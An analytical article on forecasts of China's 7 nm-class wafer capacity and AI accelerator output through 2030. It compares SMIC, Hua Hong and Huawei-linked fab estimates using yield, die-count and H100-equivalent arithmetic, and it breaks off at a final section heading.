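# Forecasts of Chinese advanced-node AI chip capacity through 2030

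## How wafer capacity becomes AI chips

An AI accelerator is a packaged chip that does the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The American company Nvidia designs the most widely used accelerators, and TSMC of Taiwan manufactures them. In China, Huawei designs the leading accelerators, the Ascend line, and Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) of Shanghai is the main domestic company able to manufacture them. Export controls by the United States and its allies keep the most capable chipmaking machines out of China, and since December 2024 US controls have also covered advanced memory. The number of accelerators China can build for itself therefore depends on government policy as much as on engineering. Analysts and journalists have published forecasts that reach to 2030, but some forecast wafers and others forecast dies, finished chips or total computing power.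 To compare these forecasts, a reader needs to know how each of these turns into the next.

### From scanner to package

Production begins with a wafer, a polished disc of silicon that is 300 mm across in modern fabs (fabrication plants). A lithography machine, or scanner, shines light through a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive film on the wafer. Other machines then etch the pattern into the material below, add metal or insulator, and polish the surface flat for the next layer. After many such rounds, the wafer carries dozens of copies of one circuit, which a saw cuts into separate pieces called dies.

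An AI accelerator combines logic dies, which do the calculating, with memory in one package. According to a study of Huawei's chip plans by the research group Epoch AI, a logic die cannot be much larger than about 850 mm², so designers place several side by side. Next to them are stacks of memory dies, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), connected to the logic by thousands of fine wires. Everything sits on an interposer, usually a passive slice of silicon with dense copper routing. Huawei's Ascend 910C, its top chip of 2025, has two logic dies of about 665 mm² each, while the Ascend 950 of 2026 has two of about 400 mm². Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank the dies to raise yield, the share of dies that work, since a defect is less likely to land on a small die. TSMC reportedly made many of the 910C's dies, whereas the 950 depends much more on SMIC.

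The industry groups its manufacturing processes into nodes with names such as "7 nm" and "5 nm". Smaller numbers indicate denser circuitry, but they no longer measure any particular feature. For example, Li and Yang (2026), in *SMIC narrows Intel's metal pitch gap*, class SMIC's N+3 process as third-generation 7 nm, yet they report that some metal lines on a Huawei phone processor made with N+3 are closer together than those on a chip made with Intel's 18A process. Transistor density is a better guide. Epoch AI puts N+3 at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, half the density of the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips, and expects SMIC's next process, N+4, to be only about 20% denser than N+3. "Advanced node" means 7 nm-class production or denser, which includes N+3, N+4 and the older N+2, though some forecasters define it differently.

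SMIC lacks the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners needed for the finest patterns, because only the Dutch firm ASML makes them and it has never sold one to China. SMIC instead uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion scanners, which expose the wafer through a film of water to sharpen the image. Their light has a wavelength of 193 nm, against 13.5 nm for EUV. According to the engineering publication Electronics360, a single DUV exposure has a nominal limit of 40 nm half-pitch (half the distance from one line to the next). To reach 20 nm and below, a fab uses multipatterning, which means splitting one layer's pattern over several exposures, or printing coarse lines and growing finer ones along their edges. This takes more machine time. At 7 nm, a single EUV layer can replace about three immersion layers. If a scanner manages two million exposures a year, it can serve 80,000 wafers that need 25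 exposures each, but only 50,000 that need 40. Each added exposure must also line up with the earlier ones to within a few nanometres, and each added step increases the risk that a stray particle or a slight misalignment will ruin a die.

An analysis on the industry site SemiWiki argues that two DUV exposures are much cheaper than a single EUV exposure. The drawbacks of using multiple DUV exposures are mainly lower throughput and more defects, and they worsen as density rises. SMIC is working at the practical limit of DUV. Semiconductor Engineering's *Single Vs. Multi-Patterning EUV* put that limit, for the most complex features, at the 10 nm and 7 nm nodes, and Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026) describes an industry consensus that mass production at 5 nm or beyond requires EUV.

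### Who makes the wafers

In August 2026, SMIC was still China's only 7 nm-class foundry (a company that makes chips to other firms' designs), according to *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026). It first made such chips in Shanghai and has been copying the approach at its Beijing plants, according to sources cited in Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*. SMIC does not label any of its facilities as advanced, so outsiders have to estimate its advanced capacity, which is one reason their figures differ so much.

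Hua Hong, the country's second-largest chipmaker, is trying to become the next producer. Dawn's *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive* (2026), a Reuters report, says that Hua Hong's foundry business, Huali, has been preparing a 7 nm process with Huawei at Fab 6 in Shanghai. Huali aimed for a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, and the Chinese designer Biren was already using the line for prototypes. Huawei reportedly plans to move part of its own AI chip production there from SMIC, according to the market research firm TrendForce. The Star's *US companies to halt AI chip shipments to China* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department ordered several toolmakers to stop certain shipments to two Hua Hong facilities. Hua Hong tightened its hold on Huali in September 2026, when its affiliate Hua Hong Grace completed the share issue for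 a 97.5% stake, as Chen (2026) reports in *Hua Hong Grace completes Huali Micoelectronics acquisition, state parent raises stake*.

The fabs with ties to Huawei are the hardest to count. In May 2025 the trade paper DIGITIMES relayed South Korean reports that Huawei controlled, directly or indirectly, seven chip firms with 11 fabs, among them PengXinWei (PXW) in Shenzhen and Dongguan Guangmao (DGGMT). Some of those sites make memory or simpler chips, so the total is a poor guide to advanced-logic capacity. Nikkei Asia describes PengXinWei as a base for research and pilot lines, and reports that production denser than 10 nm is a goal at Dongguan Guangmao. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues are more bullish in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025). They believe Huawei owns and operates a group of these fabs, and they cite reporting that the combined output could overtake SMIC's during 2026.

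Past Ascend shipments are a poor guide to what any of these companies can make. Patel and colleagues found that Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, in breach of export controls, and relied on that stock through 2024 and 2025. Estimating SMIC's capacity from Huawei's chip sales in those years would overstate it, because those sales include dies made by TSMC.

### The output formula

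Five quantities determine how many working logic dies a fab delivers in a year, with the 12 only turning months into a year:

good dies a year = wafer starts per month × 12 × utilization × share given to AI chips × gross dies per wafer × yield

Wafer starts per month is the number of wafers a fab is equipped to start processing each month, and utilization is the fraction of those it actually starts. James puts utilization at 93.7% for SMIC as a whole in the second quarter of 2026. This figure covers both its many older lines and its few advanced ones.

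The share given to AI chips is much harder to estimate, because phone processors need the same production lines. Patel and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that Ascend dies used a relatively low percentage of SMIC's capacity, since small mobile chips yielded better and made more commercial sense. The split can change quickly. Nikkei Asia's sources say that central and local governments help decide how much capacity each designer gets, and that Huawei is favoured most. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, count 15 companies seeking that capacity. A forecast of Ascend output alone must therefore use a smaller share than a forecast of all Chinese accelerators.

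Gross dies per wafer is geometry. Dividing the wafer's area by the die's area gives too high a number, because rectangular dies at the rim of a round wafer are incomplete. The chip-industry site AnySilicon gives a common correction:

gross dies = (wafer area ÷ die area) − (π × wafer diameter) ÷ (√2 × die side)

A 300 mm wafer has an area of 70,686 mm². A square die of 665 mm² has a side of 25.8 mm, and the formula gives 106.3 − 25.8 = 80.4 dies per wafer. A 400 mm² die has a side of 20 mm, and the formula gives 176.7 − 33.3 = 143.4. These figures are approximate because the formula ignores the saw lanes between dies and assumes that dies are square. *Investigation of gross die per wafer formulas* (de Vries, 2005) examined how well such formulas match an exact count as die area and shape vary. An error of one or two dies per wafer is much smaller than the uncertainty about yield.

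A production line that can start 20,000 wafers a month starts 240,000 a year at full capacity. This example assumes that every wafer is used for AI chips and that half the dies work.

| | Ascend 910C die | Ascend 950 die |
|---|---|---|
| Die area | 665 mm² | 400 mm² |
| Gross dies per wafer | 80 | 143 |
| Good dies a year at 50% yield | 9.6 million | 17.2 million |
| Two-die packages these could fill | 4.8 million | 8.6 million |
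| Packages left at 80% packaging yield | 3.8 million | 6.9 million |

Using the same 50% for both columns flatters the larger die, since at equal defect density the smaller one would yield better.

The formula can also be used to check published claims. Patel and colleagues write that at most 20,000 wafers a month would produce "millions of Ascend die per month". At 665 mm² per die, that many wafers hold 1.6 million dies, of which 0.8 million work at 50% yield, so they probably meant "per year". They also write that SMIC's whole advanced capacity could make tens of millions of dies a year. This is consistent with the formula, since their estimate of 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 gives about 22 million working dies a year at 50% yield.

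Good dies set an upper limit on finished accelerators, and memory and packaging can set a lower one:

finished accelerators = packaging yield × the smaller of (good dies ÷ dies per package) and (packages for which there is memory)

The 80% packaging yield in the table is Epoch AI's assumption for the 910C. Patel and colleagues estimate that 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) are enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, or about eight each. At that rate, the 4.8 million packages in the example would need about 38 million stacks, nearly three times the entire stockpile of foreign HBM that they say China had amassed.

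### Figures that only look comparable

Dies and packages are easy to confuse because people call both chips. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, a Bloomberg report, gives Huawei's 2026 plan as about 600,000 finished 910Cs and as many as 1.6 million dies across the Ascend line. These numbers are compatible, since each 910C uses two dies, so 600,000 of them would use 1.2 million and leave up to 400,000 for other models. A forum post by DanX, in *invezz news on Huawei*, describes the plan as 1.6 million AI chips. If every product had two dies, reading that as 1.6 million finished chips would double the true number.

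Forecasters often quote a fab's exit rate, the monthly capacity it reaches in December. If the fab is growing, multiplying that rate by twelve overstates the year's output, because capacity was lower earlier in the year and wafers take months to become finished chips. For example, a line that grows steadily from 20,000 to 40,000 wafers a month over a year starts 360,000 wafers, while multiplying the exit rate by twelve gives 480,000. If finished chips appear five months after wafer start, the lag Epoch AI applies to memory wafers, and the line started a flat 20,000 wafers a month the year before, the chips finished during the year come from about 280,000 wafers. Epoch AI found that allowing for both effects cut its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from domestic HBM to a quarter.

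Capacity is the number of wafers a fab's machines could process, whereas output is the number it produces. Nikkei Asia reports a goal of raising output to 100,000 wafers from under 20,000 within one to two years, then a more aggressive target of adding 500,000 wafers of capacity by 2030. It doesn't specify whether these figures are monthly or annual. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* describes what looks like the same plan as production of 100,000 wafers per month and half a million by 2030, so it presents the added capacity as total production.

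Estimates also differ in which nodes they count. The same Tom's Hardware article gives capacity at "22nm and below" as 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month in 2025, and a target of 100,000 for 7 nm and 5 nm. Comparing the two figures suggests that capacity will double or triple, but the starting point for 7 nm alone must be lower. A count of "28 nm and below" includes all the 28 nm and 22 nm logic that Hua Hong's Fab 6 currently makes, while a count of "7 nm and below" includes only the new line. Definitions do not explain every gap. Nikkei Asia's figure of under 20,000 covers "relatively advanced" chips, a vaguer and if anything wider class than the 7 nm and below for which Patel and colleagues estimate 45,000. Either output was far below capacity or the sources disagree about the facts.

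### Counting computing power

AI chips differ so much in computing power that forecasters often convert them into H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second. The 910C does not support that format natively, so Epoch AI compares 16-bit speeds instead. An Ascend 950 equals about half an H100. Epoch AI's totals for 2026 imply a value near 0.8 for the older 910C, whose dies are much larger. In the worked example, before packaging losses, the 910C line would make about 3.8 million H100-equivalents a year. The 950 line would make nearly 80% more dies but only about 14% more computing power, or about 4.3 million H100-equivalents a year.

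The unit leaves out memory bandwidth, the rate at which data reach the logic. Huawei sells the 950 in two versions with the same compute die, so both count as half an H100, but the 950DT moves 4 terabytes a second and the 950PR only 1.6, a serious handicap when a model is generating text. The unit also leaves out software, which can affect performance more than a chip generation does. Epoch AI cites a test in which one Nvidia system produced nearly five times as many tokens (fragments of text) under one inference program as under another. Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's, so Epoch AI expects Ascend chips to fall short of their rated performance in use. Networking could work in Huawei's favor. Huawei already links 384 Ascends into one high-speed system, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72 chips, and it plans systems of 8,192. Epoch AI considers this the area where Huawei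 competes best, but sees too little evidence from production workloads to conclude that it makes up for the weaker chips.

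## Forecasts that advanced wafer capacity will expand quickly

Analysts who expect rapid growth point first to the equipment that Chinese firms already own. They add that the state will pay for more, that Chinese chip designers have few alternatives to domestic fabs, and that other Chinese firms will soon join SMIC in making 7 nm chips. Most of them accept that SMIC's yields are poor, but argue that a fab with poor yields can still produce many chips if its backers are willing to run enough wafers through it.

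### Machines, money and customers

Export controls arrived in steps, and buyers could usually anticipate the next one. Patel and colleagues, who write for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, report that Chinese fabs have repeatedly rush-ordered years' worth of tools after the United States announced a control, because Japan and the Netherlands matched it six months later or not at all. They also noted in September 2025 that ASML could still ship its NXT:1980 immersion scanners, which are good enough for 7 nm-class logic, to China, including some SMIC sites.

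Controls aimed at individual fabs also have gaps. *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, an earlier SemiAnalysis report (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024), describes two SMIC buildings joined by an automated overhead track that carries wafers between them. One building is on the US trade blacklist, but the other can import tools for older chips. Pengjin, a firm not on the blacklist, was building its own cleanroom across the street from PengXinWei, the blacklisted Huawei-linked fab in Shenzhen. The report estimated that Huawei's fab network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, making it the fourth-largest buyer in the world. Some of that money went to memory, packaging and optics, so the figure does not measure logic capacity alone.

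Chinese toolmakers are filling some of the remaining gaps. Morgan Stanley believes that two domestic suppliers, Naura and AMEC, have replaced imported machines that used to hold back advanced production, according to Investing.com's *Morgan Stanley upgrades SMIC on rising demand for China-made AI chips*. *China Semicap* (Lin, Rasgon and colleagues, 2026), from the brokerage Bernstein, forecasts that domestic suppliers will meet 43% of China's demand for wafer equipment in 2028, up from 26% in 2026. Another Bernstein analyst, Mark Li, told Nikkei Asia that lithography is the exception.

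Chinese chip firms are investing heavily, but much of the money does not go to advanced wafer capacity. Financial News' *China's 10-Year Semiconductor Self-Reliance Battle* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expects them to invest $82 billion in 2030, 79% more than the bank had forecast a year earlier. Lin and colleagues raised their forecast of equipment spending in 2028 from $61 billion to $77 billion, mainly because of memory. They forecast roughly flat spending on logic from 2026 to 2028, but said AI demand could push it higher. Flat spending would add a similar amount of capacity each year, so the growth would not compound.

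Local government funding for chip plants does not always add advanced-node capacity. *Wuxi Pours 6 Billion Yuan into Massive Huahong Chip Expansion* (2026) describes a state-backed Hua Hong plant with capacity for 55,000 wafer starts a month, due to open by December 2027. The article calls the expansion advanced, but the plant will run specialty processes, so its wafers should not be counted as 7 nm capacity.

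Demand is the least disputed part of the case. An executive at a Chinese chip designer told Nikkei Asia that local designers used to go to TSMC or Samsung by default and now all turn to domestic fabs. SMIC's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was 36.1% higher than a year earlier, and James reports that the company told customers to expect "fairer pricing", meaning higher prices. *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) reports another revenue record in the third quarter, at $3.19 billion. SMIC's co-CEO, Zhao Haijun, attributed the unexpected part of that growth to AI-related power, specialty memory and controller chips. Fabs generally make such chips on older lines, so the record is evidence of strong AI demand but not of growth in 7 nm output.

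Patel and colleagues add that SMIC can give AI chips a larger share of its lines than outsiders assume. The phone makers Oppo and Xiaomi may still use TSMC, so SMIC does not have to make chips for all of China's phones. They also believe Huawei gets its network switches and server processors from TSMC through shell companies, which would free more SMIC wafers for Ascend chips.

The new entrants' capacity is harder to quantify. Hua Hong joined the effort because central and local governments demanded it, according to Nikkei Asia's sources, and its only published near-term goal at 7 nm is a few thousand wafers a month. Dongguan Guangmao has existed only since late 2023. Patel and colleagues give no wafer figure for the claim that Huawei's fabs could overtake SMIC, and Huawei denies controlling the 11 fabs attributed to it, according to *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* (2026).

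### What the scanners could print

Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) quantify the argument about machines in the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole*. ASML shipped 129 immersion scanners worldwide in 2024. Chinese buyers accounted for about 70% of sales, so China gained roughly 90 scanners that year, at a cost of $5 billion to $7 billion. Most belong to a series that exposes 275 to 330 wafers an hour. At the lower speed, a machine that never stopped would make 2.4 million exposures a year.

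Making a 7 nm logic chip takes more than 80 lithography steps, and on DUV machines the dozen or so most critical steps need two to four passes each. Fedasiuk and Torres conclude that the 90 machines could sustain "several million" wafer starts, presumably per year.

They leave out the last step of the calculation, but their inputs do support "several million" wafers a year. Ninety machines, each making 2.4 million passes a year, make 216 million passes in total. If all 80 steps ran on these machines, and 12 of those steps took two to four passes each, a wafer would need 92 to 116 passes, and the machines could process 1.9 to 2.3 million wafers a year. Fabs normally print the coarser layers on simpler scanners, and at 40 immersion passes per wafer the same machines could process 5.4 million.

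This is an upper limit, however, because no scanner runs without stopping, Chinese fabs also use immersion scanners for 28 nm chips and other older products, and a production line also needs etching, deposition and inspection tools. Even 1.9 million wafers a year, from one year's scanner purchases, is about 155,000 a month, more than three times the capacity that SemiAnalysis credited to SMIC at the end of 2025. The calculation shows that China probably owns enough scanners for much more 7 nm production than it has today, if it chose to use them that way and could equip the rest of the line.

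Fedasiuk and Torres expect far less for 2026. They write that China's several hundred immersion scanners will almost certainly be able to print 1.6 million logic dies that year, which is Huawei's reported target. They claim only that the machines are sufficient. The target requires little capacity. With 80 dies of the 910C's size on each wafer and a yield of 20%, the lowest figure they quote for SMIC's 5 nm process, 1.6 million good dies take 100,000 wafers a year, or about 8,300 a month. They give no yearly projection to 2030, but they warn that China will close the gap faster than policymakers expected unless the allies restrict both sales and servicing of these machines.

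### Forecasts and targets in wafers

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below would reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They called these figures conservative, and the figures exclude Huawei's own fabs. They also estimated that SMIC could make enough logic dies for more than 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026, but expected memory supply to limit actual production to about 300,000. Each 910C uses two logic dies, so 5 million chips need 10 million working dies. If capacity averaged 52,500 wafers a month over the year, the wafers would hold about 50 million dies of that size, and only one in five would have to be a working Ascend die.

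Goldman Sachs published the longest forecast in August 2026. Kim (2026), in *CXMT to Be Self-Sufficient for Half of DRAM Needs by 2028*, gives the most detail. The bank expects SMIC to add capacity for 30,000 to 50,000 advanced wafers a month every year from 2026 to 2031, then 20,000 a year until 2035. By the end of 2030, SMIC's monthly capacity would be 150,000 to 250,000 wafers higher than at the end of 2025. The SemiAnalysis series stops in 2027, but extending it gives a total capacity of 140,000 wafers a month in 2030 if SMIC keeps adding 20,000 a year, or about 190,000 if it keeps growing by a third a year.

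SMIC's guidance makes the first year of Goldman's forecast look ambitious. Zhao expected the company to add about 40,000 wafers of monthly capacity across all nodes during 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years*. Three-quarters of that new capacity would have to be advanced for even the low end of Goldman's range to be right. The SemiAnalysis forecast would require 15,000 of the 40,000 wafers to be advanced.

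The largest figures are targets, reported from unnamed sources or industry talk. In February 2026, two people told Nikkei Asia about the goal of 100,000 wafers, but only one mentioned the further 500,000 by 2030. Nikkei Asia said it was unclear whether output could rise that much under US controls, and an executive at a foreign toolmaker that supplies SMIC doubted that fabs could expand very quickly.

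The figure of 150,000 to 160,000 wafers a month by the end of 2027, often cited as a forecast by the Swiss bank UBS, is also a target. In the note that Tom's Hardware quotes, UBS analysts wrote that earlier industry discussions had suggested China was aiming for it. Tom's Hardware says the figure covers 22 nm, 28 nm and below, although the quoted passages mention only "advanced" fabs. If it does cover those nodes, the target includes production lines that could never make an Ascend die, and it isn't comparable with SemiAnalysis's figure of 80,000.

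The same note is also unclear about whether its figures are total capacity or capacity added each year. UBS wrote that the "combined capacity expansion" of several advanced fabs could be 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month or more in 2026, up from 30,000 to 50,000 in 2025. Tom's Hardware treats these numbers as total capacity, in which case capacity would have to almost triple during 2027 to reach the target. Read literally, they are the capacity added each year. The fabs would then add 80,000 to 110,000 wafers a month over two years, and a third year like 2026 would bring them close to the target. The literal reading makes the figures more consistent, and it would mean that UBS expected faster growth than SemiAnalysis did, at least under a looser definition.

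Morgan Stanley's figures conflict. Investing.com reports that the bank expected capacity at 7 nm and below to rise from 22,000 wafers a month in 2025 to 42,000 in 2026. The Vietnamese site index.vn reports a Morgan Stanley series for 12 nm and below that reaches 20,000 in 2027, 42,000 in 2028 and 50,000 in 2030. Capacity at 12 nm and below includes capacity at 7 nm and below, so it cannot be smaller. The second series may count only wafers for AI chips, which would explain the conflict. Zafar, in *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*, reports that the bank once expected SMIC to make at most 18,000 AI-chip wafers a month by 2027, close to index.vn's figure of 20,000.

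| Source | What it counts | Wafers a month | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | SMIC, 7 nm and below | 45,000 at end 2025; 60,000 in 2026; 80,000 in 2027 | Forecast |
| Goldman Sachs, in Kim | SMIC, advanced | 30,000–50,000 added each year, 2026–2031 | Forecast |
| Morgan Stanley, in *Morgan Stanley upgrades SMIC on rising demand for China-made AI chips* | 7 nm and below | 22,000 in 2025; 42,000 in 2026 | Forecast |
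| Morgan Stanley, in index.vn | 12 nm and below, perhaps AI chips only | 20,000 in 2027; 42,000 in 2028; 50,000 in 2030 | Forecast |
| Nikkei Asia | "Relatively advanced" chips, period not stated | Under 20,000 now; 100,000 in one to two years; 500,000 more by 2030 | Target |
| UBS, in Tom's Hardware | "Advanced", perhaps 28 nm and below | 150,000–160,000 by end 2027 | Target |

### Fewer than 20,000 or 45,000

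The forecasts differ almost as much about the present as about the future. China Daily (2025) also gives a high starting point of nearly 50,000 wafers a month for SMIC's production in 2025, but Tom's Hardware attributes almost the same figure to SemiAnalysis, so the two figures may not be independent. Morgan Stanley's figure of 22,000 is much closer to Nikkei Asia's figure of fewer than 20,000.

Part of the difference may come from equipment that SMIC has bought but is not yet using. Zhao told investors in early 2026 that SMIC had bought some key equipment before the supporting equipment, and that the machines might not form production lines that year. SemiAnalysis studies satellite images of fabs and estimates equipment purchases, so it could easily count capacity that is not yet working, whereas Nikkei Asia's sources were describing output. Timing also widens the gap a little, because 45,000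 is the rate reached in December 2025, and wafers started that month became finished chips only in 2026.

Yield could account for more. Goldman expects the supply of wafers at 7 nm and below to grow by 46% a year for ten years, reaching 410,000 a month in 2035. That implies a supply of about 9,300 a month in 2025, well below every estimate of what SMIC processes. But Goldman puts SMIC's yield at 23% in 2026, and at that yield SMIC would have to process about 40,000 wafers to get 9,300 wafers' worth of good chips, which is close to the SemiAnalysis figure. Goldman may therefore be counting only usable output, and Nikkei Asia's sources may have done the same.

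Goldman's 2035 forecast fits this explanation less well. At the 75% yield the bank assumes for that year, 410,000 wafers' worth of good chips would take about 547,000 actual wafers. Goldman's additions for SMIC total between 260,000 and 380,000, so other companies would have to supply most of the rest. Yield also can't explain Morgan Stanley's figure of 22,000, which Investing.com describes as capacity. SMIC had probably installed machines for around 40,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and was getting far fewer wafers' worth of working chips from them, but analysts seem to disagree about the installed capacity as well.

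How plausible a given level in 2030 looks depends on capacity at the end of 2025. The table shows the steady annual growth needed over the five years from then, assuming the 2030 target is monthly. It includes both 500,000 and 600,000 because the target could mean half a million in total or half a million on top of the first 100,000.

| Wafers a month at end 2030 | Growth per year from 20,000 | Growth per year from 45,000 |
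|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 20% | 2% |
| 200,000 | 58% | 35% |
| 500,000 | 90% | 62% |
| 600,000 | 97% | 68% |

Reaching 200,000 wafers a month would require growth only slightly faster than SemiAnalysis already forecasts, provided that SMIC really started at 45,000. If it started at 20,000, capacity would have to grow 58% a year for five years. The official target is out of line with the forecasts from either starting point. Meeting it would require adding 91,000 to 116,000 wafers of monthly capacity every year, about two to four times what Goldman expects from SMIC, and Hua Hong and the Huawei-linked fabs would have to contribute on a scale for which nobody has published evidence. The nearer-term goal of 100,000 is closer to the forecasts. Reaching it from 45,000 in two years would require growth of 49% a year. SMIC is forecast to reach 80,000 in 2027, so the other fabs would have to supply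 the remaining 20,000.

### Why self-sufficiency says little about computing power

Several banks forecast the share of Chinese demand that domestic firms will meet. These percentages measure different things, so they are not directly comparable with each other or with the wafer forecasts.

Li (2026), in *China chip profits jump 18.5-fold on AI demand*, reports an estimate for DIGITIMES that China will be 66% self-sufficient at advanced nodes by 2035. This matches Goldman's forecast, reported in Caixin's *China’s Advanced Chip Supply to Surge 46% Annually Through 2035, Goldman Says* (2026), that the shortfall will shrink from 92% in 2025 to 34% in 2035. These percentages cover wafers for all advanced chips, including those for phones. Goldman expects demand to reach 619,000 wafers a month by 2035.

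Zuhair reports in *China’s AI Chip Output Is Expected to Far Exceed Domestic Demand* that Bernstein thought Chinese supply of AI chips could pass domestic demand by 2028. That forecast assumes that Huawei overcomes its shortages of both fab capacity and memory. Nikkei Asia's sources, however, thought that even a drastic increase in output would be unlikely to satisfy local demand for advanced logic.

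Morgan Stanley measures self-sufficiency in money. According to index.vn, the bank expected domestic suppliers to provide 76% of China's AI GPUs by 2030, up from 33% in 2024. The article values the AI chip market at $51 billion in 2030 and the GPU market at $67 billion. Since 51 is 76% of 67, the smaller number is almost certainly the domestic suppliers' revenue. *China's AI Accelerators* (Chan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bank had raised its forecast to 86% by April 2026.

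The computing power a dollar buys can differ severalfold between chips. The next table combines the Chinese market prices that Chan and colleagues list, some of which are estimates, with H100-equivalents calculated using Epoch AI's method. The H20 is a weakened chip that Nvidia designed to comply with US export rules, and Cambricon is one of Huawei's main domestic rivals.

| Chip | Price in China | H100-equivalents | Price per H100-equivalent |
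|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | $10,000 | 0.8 | $12,500 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | $8,571 | 0.5 | $17,000 |
| Cambricon MLU690 | $17,143 | 0.7 | $24,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | $30,000 | 1.0 | $30,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | $12,143 | 0.15 | $81,000 |

At these prices, $51 billion would buy 4.1 million H100-equivalents if spent entirely on 910Cs, or 2.1 million if spent entirely on MLU690s. Prices in 2030 will differ, and Chan and colleagues report that some vendors have already begun cutting theirs. The domestic share of spending can also understate the domestic share of computing power, because Chinese chips cost less per unit of computing power than the Nvidia chips in the table.

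A high self-sufficiency percentage is also compatible with a small total supply of chips. If Beijing or Washington blocked all foreign accelerators, China would become 100% self-sufficient without making any more chips. Domestic suppliers can also use foreign fabs. Chan and colleagues recommend the Chinese designer Iluvatar partly because TSMC makes some of its chips within the export rules. Sales of those chips raise the domestic share of the market but use no Chinese advanced wafers.

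## Forecasts that logic fabrication will stay the limit

Some analysts and US officials think SMIC processes many wafers but delivers few working AI chips, and that this will improve only slowly. They argue that large dies yield poorly when made without EUV, and that phone processors and other chips compete for the same wafers. If they are right, a shortage of working logic dies will limit Chinese accelerator production even after memory becomes plentiful.

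### Estimates for 2025

The lowest official figure came from Jeffrey Kessler, the US Commerce Department official in charge of export controls. In June 2025 Kessler told a congressional hearing that Huawei could make just 200,000 Ascend chips that year (Bloomberg Law, *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025*, 2025). *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* quotes Kessler as saying that production capacity would be "at or below 200,000". Kessler added that China was catching up quickly and that no one should take comfort from the figure.

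Other estimates are higher. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, writes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that sources familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000 chips. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* relays a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output, which implies about 300,000 in 2025. Epoch AI later estimated that Huawei had produced 800,000 Ascend units in 2025, four times Kessler's ceiling.

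Part of the spread comes from what each source counts. Bloomberg's figure covers only the 910C, while Epoch AI's also includes the older 910B, which has a single logic die. The Decoder reports that SemiAnalysis projected 805,000 units for 2025, but McGuire says SemiAnalysis estimated only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips because of a memory shortage. McGuire's range may be for 2026, for which SemiAnalysis forecast about 300,000.

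Kessler may also have meant only chips with Chinese-made dies. In that case, the 200,000 figure could be correct even if Huawei finished 800,000 chips, because Huawei had another source of dies.

### The dies that TSMC made

Huawei bought its stockpile of TSMC dies through shell companies. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Acquired Over 2 Million AI Chip Dies Manufactured by TSMC* (2025) cites an early count of more than two million by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. SemiAnalysis later counted 2.9 million, enough for 800,000 910Bs, which use one die each, and 1.05 million 910Cs, which combine two of the same dies in one package.

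That stock was large enough to supply all the Ascend chips Huawei is thought to have shipped in 2024 and 2025. SemiAnalysis's figures, as reported by The Decoder, are 507,000 units in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. If all the 2024 units were 910Bs and all the 2025 units were 910Cs, they contained 2.1 million dies. If a fifth of the packages failed in assembly, Huawei would have used 2.6 million dies. The shipments are therefore consistent with SMIC having made no Ascend dies, but they don't prove it.

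Outsiders have misjudged where Huawei's AI chips were made before. When details of the 910B's 665 mm² die first emerged, Tom's Hardware reported that SMIC was believed to have made it on a 7 nm-class process. Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C* later reported that a teardown of the 910C had found a TSMC die and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. A teardown covers only a few samples, so it cannot establish SMIC's share of the total. McGuire conceded in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that the number of 910B dies made at SMIC is unknown.

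SMIC could replace the stockpile quickly if the higher capacity estimates are right. At 80 dies per wafer and a 20% yield, 2.9 million good dies require about 181,000 wafers, or four months of production at the 45,000 wafers a month that SemiAnalysis estimated for SMIC at the end of 2025. SMIC's AI output would be as low as 200,000 chips a year only if several things went badly at once.

In the ChinaTalk interview, McGuire offered two sets of assumptions that show how this could happen. In the generous set, 30% of dies work, 75% of packages survive assembly and 50% of wafers go to AI chips. In the pessimistic set, the figures are 10%, 50% and 25%. The table shows the results of both sets for the 910C, using Morgan Stanley's and SemiAnalysis's estimates of 2025 capacity.

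| Assumptions | 910Cs a year from 22,000 wafers a month | 910Cs a year from 45,000 wafers a month |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 130,000 | 270,000 |
| Generous | 1.2 million | 2.4 million |

Kessler's figure fits only the pessimistic row. Switching between capacity estimates changes the result by a factor of two, while switching between assumptions about yields and wafer share changes it by a factor of nine. So the case for a logic bottleneck depends much more on yields and wafer share than on how many machines SMIC owns.

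### What production in 2026 tests

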